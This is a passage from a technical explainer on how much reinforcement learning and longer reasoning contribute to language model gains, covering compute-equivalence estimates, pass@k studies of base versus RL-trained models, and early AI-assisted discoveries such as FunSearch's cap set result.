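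OpenAI would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond without reasoning training. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for other OpenAI models, two Claude models, and two mathematics tests: the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of the AIME. The multiples ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for these models, so the gain was large relative to the extra compute. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, so a gain equal to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute amounts to about half a generation.

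The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Ho and Berg had few models to fit, and they had to guess which non-reasoning model each reasoning model came from (o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o). They also left out improvements in pretraining methods. If later GPT models improved partly because of such methods, extra compute alone would produce smaller gains than the curve implies, and the true gain from reasoning is larger than the estimate.

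The gain was also uneven. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. They barely improved at writing fiction or at GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken. On most other tests, they scored at least 5 points higher.

Ease of checking probably explains much of this pattern, because a program can mark a mathematics answer but not a short story. It doesn't explain all of it, since o1 and o3-mini also beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers. Most benchmark questions have checkable answers, so a gain on 90% of benchmarks doesn't mean a gain on 90% of useful work.

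### Better answers or longer ones?

Developers train reasoning models differently from ordinary ones, and reasoning models also write much more before answering. Spending more computation on each answer is called inference scaling.

Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought of adjustable length. They assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking comes from the training, and the further gain from turning extended thinking on comes from the longer answers. The two gains were about equal. If together they amounted to a tenfold increase in effective compute, each multiplied it by about 3.2, since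 $3.2 \times 3.2 \approx 10$.

The philosopher Toby Ord re-analysed the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He plotted each score against the logarithm of the number of tokens the model wrote. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay on a nearly straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly below it.

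Ord measured the vertical distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to the line. This is how much better the newer model would do with answers of the same length, and Ord called it the RL boost. The rest of the gain came from moving along the line to longer answers:

$$\underbrace{R(n_1)-B(n_0)}_{\text{total gain}}=\underbrace{R(n_0)-B(n_0)}_{\text{RL boost}}+\underbrace{R(n_1)-R(n_0)}_{\text{longer answers}}$$

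Here $B$ is the older model's score, $R$ is the newer model's score, $n_0$ is the older model's usual answer length and $n_1$ is the longest length that Epoch AI tested.

| Test | RL boost at equal length | Longer answers | Total gain | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points | 63% |
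| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each cost about 30 times as much to generate. The split for mock AIME is the least reliable of the three because a straight line fits badly when scores range from near the bottom of the scale to far up it. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the RL boost was still much the smaller part of the gain.

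This whole analysis assumes that the newer model was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic called the newer model without extended thinking an "upgraded version" of the older one, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Ord argues that his conclusion would be even stronger if the assumption were wrong, because part of the small boost at equal answer length would then come from a better base model. He is right about that boost, but a better base model might also make better use of long answers, so the gain attributed to longer answers could change too.

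Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also already a post-trained assistant. The split therefore measures what reasoning training added to an assistant, unlike the R1-Zero result, which starts from a base model.

### Why Ord and Epoch AI disagree

Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty but counted the benefit of the extra length as a gain from training. Ord compared the models at equal length, and so counted that benefit as a gain from using more compute at inference.

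The estimates also use different units, which could explain part of their disagreement. Suppose training raises a score from 10% to 25%, and longer answers then raise it to 50%. Measured in percentage points, the gains are 15 and 25, so longer answers account for 63% of the total. But each step also triples the odds of a correct answer, from 1:9 to 1:3 and then to 1:1. On an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's, each tripling of the odds corresponds to the same multiple of compute, so training and longer answers each account for half the gain.

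Ord's correction for answer length is sound. His split between gains from training and gains from longer answers is also the better guide to cost, because a company pays for training once but for longer answers with every question.

This split is a poor guide to what caused the gain. Ord writes that RL taught the model to make productive use of answers up to 30 times as long. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have used the extra tokens, the 28 points on MATH depended on RL as much as the other 6 did. The imitation ceiling concerns whether the model would have improved without RL, so all 34 points may count as gains from RL.

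### Does more RL keep helping?

The first reasoning models used little RL, and developers could add more. Later in October 2025, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used two graphs from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to estimate how much the extra RL would improve results. One plotted o1's AIME score against RL compute and the other against the compute used for each answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both axes appeared to cover about a hundredfold increase in compute.

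A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes

$$\frac{60}{16.5}\approx 3.6$$

tenfold increases in RL. Ord rounded this to four, so RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in thinking. A graph from the launch of o3 fits this fairly well: across a roughly 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, the AIME score went from about 26% to 88%.

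RL was still good value because spending on it started so low. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. That is less than 10% more, for the same improvement as making every answer three times as long. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, though, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought developers were close to this point and that cheap gains from RL would end after perhaps one more jump.

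Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes both halves of the pessimistic conclusion. One objection is that the price of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Some of the trend may be an illusion, because small models trained to copy larger ones do better on benchmarks than they do elsewhere.

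The other objection is that Ord read two slopes off a few points on unlabelled graphs. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If the slope in OpenAI's graph doubled, a 60-point gain from RL would take fewer than two tenfold increases in compute instead of nearly four, which is no more than thinking needs. The survey of DeepSeek reproductions also reports a gain from a better method, VAPO, which reached 60.4% on the AIME, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's own run on the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

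Epoch AI's objection about thin data seems right. The 10,000-fold figure describes OpenAI's methods for one kind of mathematics test in 2024, and it isn't a general law. But later success with more RL doesn't refute the figure. The company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used 20 times as much RL on the same pretrained model and that the model's coding ability kept improving. Even at the slope in OpenAI's graph, a 20-fold increase would add about 21 points. Ord argued that such gains would become too expensive, not that they would stop.

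Ord also assumed that scaling up pretraining had stalled, so once RL became too expensive, models could improve only by writing longer answers. That assumption no longer holds, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026.

### How RL's share of training compute grew

Developers publish few figures, so the table mixes disclosures with outside estimates. It gives RL or post-training compute as a multiple of pretraining compute.

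| Model | When | Multiple of pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | about 0.01 | Ord's illustration |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 0.036 | DeepSeek's GPU-hours |
| o3 | 2025 | about 0.1 | Ord's illustration |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | under 0.05 (all post-training) | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 1 | Chart from its developer, xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | more than 1 (all post-training) | Cursor |
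| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 5.7 (all post-training) | Second-hand outside estimate |

The firmest figure for RL compute is for R1-Zero. DeepSeek ran its RL training on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of roughly $202,000. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts DeepSeek's reported total for training V3 at 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million. RL therefore added 3.6% to the compute and cost of training V3.

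Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used an estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL, or 20% of pretraining. DeepSeek later reported that all the reasoning training for R1 and R1-Zero cost $294,000 in total. Outside estimates for other companies could be just as far off.

The same analysis includes reasoning models trained with even less RL. The RL compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was under 1% of its base model's pretraining compute, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning it was under 0.01%. Both had first learned to imitate solutions written by other reasoning models, so their developers didn't have to use RL to teach what those models had already learned.

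In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute roughly equaled its pretraining compute.

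The newest figure is also the weakest evidence. Digital Applied (2026) relays an estimate by the training company DataCamp that about 85% of the compute behind Cursor's Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. The rest went into Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open model that Cursor started from. The 85% may include training other than RL. For the previous version, Composer 2, Cursor first continued pretraining on code-heavy text, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor is also not typical of the industry, because it specialises in coding and takes its base model from another company.

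These shares also depend on whether one counts GPU-hours or calculations. RL spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed and pretraining 15% to 35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that divided its GPU-hours equally would do a third of its calculations in RL. R1-Zero's RL share would similarly fall from 3.6% of GPU-hours to about 1.8% of calculations.

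Failed and exploratory runs also complicate estimates of training compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, reports fine-tuning it at four different settings in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs used nearly 37,000 GPU-hours in total, and counting only one would cut that figure by three quarters.

RL's share of training compute is a poor guide to its share of the gain. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME from RL that used a small fraction of its training compute, while later models used far more RL compute to improve from a higher starting point.

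### OpenAI relied on RL more than its rivals

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and more RL compute alone drove 18 months of the company's gains. OpenAI later published nearly identical pretraining losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which supports their account for o1 and o3.

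Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale, gives a rough measure of the effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining but no reasoning training, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. At OpenAI, the larger gain therefore came from RL and the longer answers it made useful.

Other companies relied less on reinforcement learning (RL) than OpenAI did. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from more pretraining. They estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training had used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining when it launched, and that the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models was about 5% in January 2026. These estimates come from an industry newsletter, not from the companies. If they are even roughly right, RL can't account for all of the industry's progress in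 2024 and 2025, though it could account for most of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's own balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning has probably changed since then. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the company had fixed its pretraining problems, and soon afterwards its loss began falling quickly. A split measured on the first reasoning models shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026.

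### Why no single share exists

Even complete data from every company would not produce one correct percentage. Suppose a developer has a weak and a strong base model, and tests both with and without RL (the scores are invented):

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 5% | 10% |
| Strong base model | 15% | 78% |

The strong model with RL scores 73 points higher than the weak model without it. If the developer improves the base model first, pretraining adds 10 points and RL then adds 63, so RL gets 86% of the credit. If the developer adds RL first, RL adds 5 points and the better base model then adds 68, so RL gets 7%.

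Both calculations are correct. Better pretraining alone adds 10 points, RL alone adds 5, and combining them adds another 58. Counting either step last attributes all 58 to it. Averaging the two orders gives RL 34 points, or 47% of the gain, but that is only a convention for sharing the credit.

Ord's split has the same problem. He added RL first and longer answers second, so he credited longer answers with any gain that required both. Reversing the order would mean first giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30 times as many tokens. If that produced no gain, RL's share on MATH would be all 34 points instead of 6. Ord's data don't include Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing answers of that length, so they can't show whether it would improve.

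Experiments suggest that pretraining and RL interact this way. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because it let them control both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on automatically generated lines of analysis, and then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

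Over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute $C$ added a roughly constant amount $B$ to the score:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Models pretrained on more games had both a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$ and a larger $B$, so they scored higher at the same amount of RL and improved faster as RL continued. If pretraining and RL contributed separately, more pretraining would raise $R_{\text{ref}}$ without changing $B$. The researchers found the same pattern when they pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Cursor also found that lowering the pretraining loss of Composer 2 improved its results after RL.

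Shen and colleagues then asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. When compute was scarce, nearly all of it belonged in pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for a weak start. With more compute, the best share for RL grew, rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. These models are tiny and chess is narrow, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems, but the direction matches what developers did after 2024. Companies that had already built strong base models had good reason to spend additional money on RL.

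Because pretraining and RL interact, subtracting RL's supposed share from a finished model's score is also a bad way to test the imitation ceiling. The resulting estimate of the base model's ability depends on which stage is credited first. Testing the base model directly avoids this problem, provided that the test allows enough attempts for the model to show what it can do.

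## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or bring out those already in the base model?

The 62 points that DeepSeek's base model gained on the AIME don't show whether RL taught it to solve the extra problems or made it more likely to write solutions it already produced occasionally. Researchers try to tell which happened by letting the base model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

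### Scoring many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. Its pass@k on that problem is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.02 per attempt. After RL, it solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the rest.

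| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

In this invented case, the trained model scores 24 times as high as the base model with one attempt per problem. The two score the same at about 80 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model still fails on a fifth of them. RL made the model much more useful without enabling it to solve any new problems.

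Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often $k$ answers drawn from that pile would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one answer in four is correct, for example, pass@2 is $1-3/6$, or 50%.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained using RL that rewarded only correct answers. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The six tests ranged from school word problems to the AIME. Each model had up to 128 attempts at a problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on the AIME. The base models' prompts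 contained no solved examples, although these would probably have helped them.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of 272 questions from the Minerva paper, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two trained models with especially strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead. The same pattern appeared in coding and in mathematics with pictures, although most of those comparisons used starting models that had already had some post-training.

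The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of them. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, so it could easily have written similar ones, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

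They also ran RL themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on 821 others as training went on.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement in single-answer scores and barely lowered the score at 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the single-answer score by 3 points but lowered the 256-attempt score by more than 4 points.

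Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and on MATH problems all six produced models that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. The claim in their summary that base models outscore RL-trained models on every benchmark once $k$, the number of attempts, is large is therefore slightly too strong. Their data better support the claim that RL added very little than the claim that it always removes abilities.

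Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Its network was the same size, so size wasn't what had limited the base model. It needed better text to imitate. (R1 had been through RL itself, so this doesn't show where the better reasoning first came from.)

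RL can produce new strategies in other settings, as when AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because it has vastly more possible moves. A model that started from nothing would almost never write anything worth rewarding, so RL has to begin with a pretrained model, and the answers it samples then stay close to what pretraining made likely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument that, without outside exploration, RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly reweights solutions the model already samples, while distillation and search can supply others. There is also a little evidence from inside the networks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed the probabilities of a model's final output but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

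### Better answers without training

A high pass@256 shows that a base model sometimes writes correct answers, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) obtained many of these answers in a single attempt, without training the model or checking its answers. Their method favours whole answers that the base model considers highly probable.

Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time, so it can steer the model away from the most likely full answer. Suppose a solution can start with token A or token B. A leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, and B leads to two answers with 30% each. The most likely answer starts with A, but B is the more likely first token, at 60%. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probability to the fourth power and rescales, the model picks A only 16% of the time.

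Karan and Du instead raise the probability of the *whole answer* to the fourth power:

$$\frac{0.4^4}{0.4^4+0.3^4+0.3^4}\approx 61\%$$

This sum over every possible answer to a mathematics problem is too large to compute, so the algorithm approximates it. The model writes a stretch of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, compares the probabilities of the two versions and tends to keep the more probable one. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next stretch. The process uses almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

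The table gives single-answer scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RL version had trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH, the sampling method recovered 25 of the 29 points that RL had added, and just lowering the temperature recovered 19. On programming, the sampling method did better than RL. For this model, most of the improvement in single answers therefore required no new learning.

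However, the comparison used a mild form of RL. The trained model's answers to MATH problems averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, whereas R1-Zero's answers could run to tens of thousands. The results therefore don't show that better sampling would let DeepSeek's base model match R1-Zero.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can get a short answer right by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one with a probability of

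$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 64\%$$

On a test with four options per question, ten random guesses would be enough for 94%.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had solved 25 such school word problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning behind at least one correct answer. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the researchers first removed problems whose answers a model could guess without any working. The base model had solved seven of the remaining hard problems, five of them soundly, with one case too unclear to judge. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly.

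Those numbers are small, and a larger check found more of a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct answer only if another language model also judged its reasoning to be correct. The paper found that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and that RL compared more favorably with the base models on this stricter measure than on ordinary pass@k. The judging model can also make mistakes.

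Programming problems are the best check against lucky guesses, because a program will hardly ever pass a whole set of tests by luck. Base models overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning on these problems too. Lucky guesses probably inflate base models' mathematics scores at large $k$, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

### ProRL and the puzzles where RL kept its lead

The best-known claim that RL adds abilities comes from a 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method that trains a model for much longer than usual while keeping its answers varied. According to the paper's title, ProRL "expands reasoning boundaries". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, ran a harder test of this claim in *The Invisible Leash*. They compared the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model with the model it was trained from, using up to 16,384 attempts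 per problem.

Some of the problems came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. Each pair of figures in the table gives the scores before and after ProRL.

| Puzzle | One attempt | Many attempts | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 2,048 |
| Dice probabilities | 0% → 18% | 100% → 100% | 8,192 |
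| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% | 1,024 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% | 4,096 |
| Transforming rows of digits (arc_1d) | 1% → 4% | 57% → 68% | 2,048 |
| boxnet, answered with a structured list | 2% → 10% | 35% → 49% | 16,384 |

On the first two puzzles, the starting model caught up with ProRL, and at counting legs it overtook it. ProRL stayed ahead on the last three. The starting model seems likely to catch up on the 20-point graph puzzle with more attempts, since it went from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096. On boxnet, the gap was as wide at 16,384 attempts as at any smaller number, so this is the clearest case of RL enabling a model to solve new problems.

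Across about 3,400 questions, a later version of ProRL solved only 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. It failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

Formatting accounts for some of ProRL's original advantage. ProRL had learned the expected answer format by training on Reasoning Gym puzzles, while the starting model often wrote answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more forms of answer, but they think formatting may still explain part of the remaining advantage. The starting model also wasn't a base model, because it had already been trained on R1's solutions. The comparison therefore shows what RL adds to a model that imitates an RL-trained model, which makes it less relevant to the imitation ceiling.

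### Learning from problems a model never solves

There is a mechanical reason why ordinary RL seldom adds anything. GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If every attempt at a problem fails, every $r_i$ equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

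*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks at problems the model can solve. If one attempt in eight at a problem succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise it and only makes the model's answers less varied. Since most RL training goes into such problems, pass@256 would tend to fall even if the model were also learning to solve new ones.

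To test this, the researchers tracked problems that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary RL made some of them solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, by making the failed answers less likely, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A method based on this idea raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30.

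Failing a problem 256 times is fairly weak evidence that a model can't solve it. A model with a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row 46% of the time, and it may well succeed in the next 256. Some abilities that seem new after reinforcement learning will therefore be ones the base model already had but failed to show by chance.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got larger gains with help from a stronger model in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. The stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and they trained the smaller model to imitate the solutions before applying RL. Average pass@256 on two years of the AIME and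 on MATH rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

Chance can't explain a gain that large, because it would have produced about as many newly failed problems as newly solved ones. The five starting models left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model's failures separately. The trained models solved 226 of these and failed on only 38 that the starting models could solve.

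But the experiment doesn't isolate RL. The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The test conditions may also have lowered the starting models' scores. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was already a reasoning model, yet it solved none of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME on its first attempt and only five in 256 attempts. A reasoning model should do far better, so some of the improvement may have come from overcoming a poor test set-up.

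In the same paper, ordinary RL without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. With Llama 3.1, ordinary RL lowered the score on all three tests. The effect of RL evidently depends a great deal on the starting model.

The answer may also depend on what the model has already seen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, RL mostly improved pass@1, perhaps because there was less left to discover. The pass@32 gain may not reflect new abilities, though, because base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed more than 32 attempts to match the RL-trained models.

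### When does a rare success count as an ability?

A base model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts also produces 4,999 wrong answers. If a program can check them, finding the right one only takes more computation. Without a checker, the user can't tell which answer is right, and choosing the most common one fails whenever some wrong answer appears more often. For practical purposes, the model then can't solve the problem, and RL that raises its success rate to 60% has given it a new ability.

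This objection to pass@k is partly right. Pass@k measures which solutions a pretrained model can produce, however rarely, and usefulness is a separate question. But the measure needs a limit on the number of attempts, because even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of them, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Limits such as 256 or 16,384 reflect how much compute researchers had available.

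Long solutions make the distinction harder still. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so every experiment described here would probably record the problem as unsolvable. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 12% of the time:

$$0.5^{20}\approx 0.000001,\qquad 0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

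Measured by pass@k, RL has added an ability, even though the model could already do each step. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this happened on the puzzles where ProRL kept its lead. For tasks with many steps, "adding" an ability and "bringing out" an existing one may describe the same change.

### What each answer means for the imitation ceiling

If RL mostly selects among solutions that the base model already produces, then predicting text taught the model more than its single-answer scores suggest, and any ceiling on base models is higher than those scores imply. Cotton-Barratt's exception for RL would then matter less, because much of the gain credited to RL would have come from pretraining. The base model could also occasionally do anything the RL-trained model could do, so a superhuman result from the trained model would be evidence against a human-level ceiling on either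 one.

If RL adds new abilities, Cotton-Barratt, Silver and Sutton were right that models needed something beyond imitation. Superhuman results from RL-trained systems would then not show that base models can exceed human level.

For small models on short mathematics and programming problems, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning (RL) brings out abilities already in the base model. Better sampling from the base model reproduced most of RL's gain in single-answer accuracy, and trained models solved few problems that their base models couldn't. The exceptions are mostly puzzles unlike ordinary text, or cases where a teacher helped.

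That raises the estimate of what base models can do, but not above the level of human experts. The 7-billion-parameter model needed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, and an answer key to check them, to solve 23 of 30 AIME problems.

### From small models to the largest ones

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the training runs were short. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps on about 7,500 problems and warn that their findings may not hold for larger models or more varied data. R1-Zero was trained for more than 70 times as many steps, on far more problems.

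More RL could either expand or shrink the range of problems a model can solve. In the run by Yue and colleagues, longer training steadily reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 preserved slightly more of that range, and they left open whether a model trained with RL on a larger scale would eventually surpass its base model. A stronger base model will also solve more of the hard problems at least once during training, which gives RL correct answers to reward.

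Most of these experiments reward a single written answer, but frontier developers now also train models on tasks that take several steps. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again, so it acts on information that was in neither its training text nor its prompt. Yue and colleagues propose this kind of interaction as a way for RL to exceed the base model's abilities, but they didn't test it.

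The tests become less informative as models get bigger. After RL, one of the 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues examined could solve 8 questions that it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve 23 others, out of 2,950. Its starting model had already solved 93% of the questions on the mathematics tests, so RL could add very little there. To find out what RL adds to a frontier model, researchers would need problems that its base model fails to solve even in thousands of attempts.

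## Have language models found answers that no human had?

A perfect exam score can't show that a model exceeds what people collectively know, because somebody already knows the answers. Solving an open problem can, provided nobody has already published the solution somewhere obscure. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature.

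### A search loop with a checker

The best-known early discovery came from FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in December 2023. It worked on the cap set problem, which concerns the $3^8 = 6{,}561$ lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The card game Set uses the same rule with four digits. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. The largest anyone had found had 496 lists, and FunSearch found one with 512.

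The model wrote short programs that gave every possible list a priority, instead of writing out the 512 lists itself. A fixed routine then added lists in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch scored each program by the size of the cap set it produced, put some of the best programs back into the prompt and asked the model for a better one. It repeated this on the order of a million times.

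This only works because checking is so cheap. Any two lists determine the third list on their line, so to check a cap set of 512, a computer has to look up one list for each pair:

$$\binom{512}{2} = 130{,}816$$

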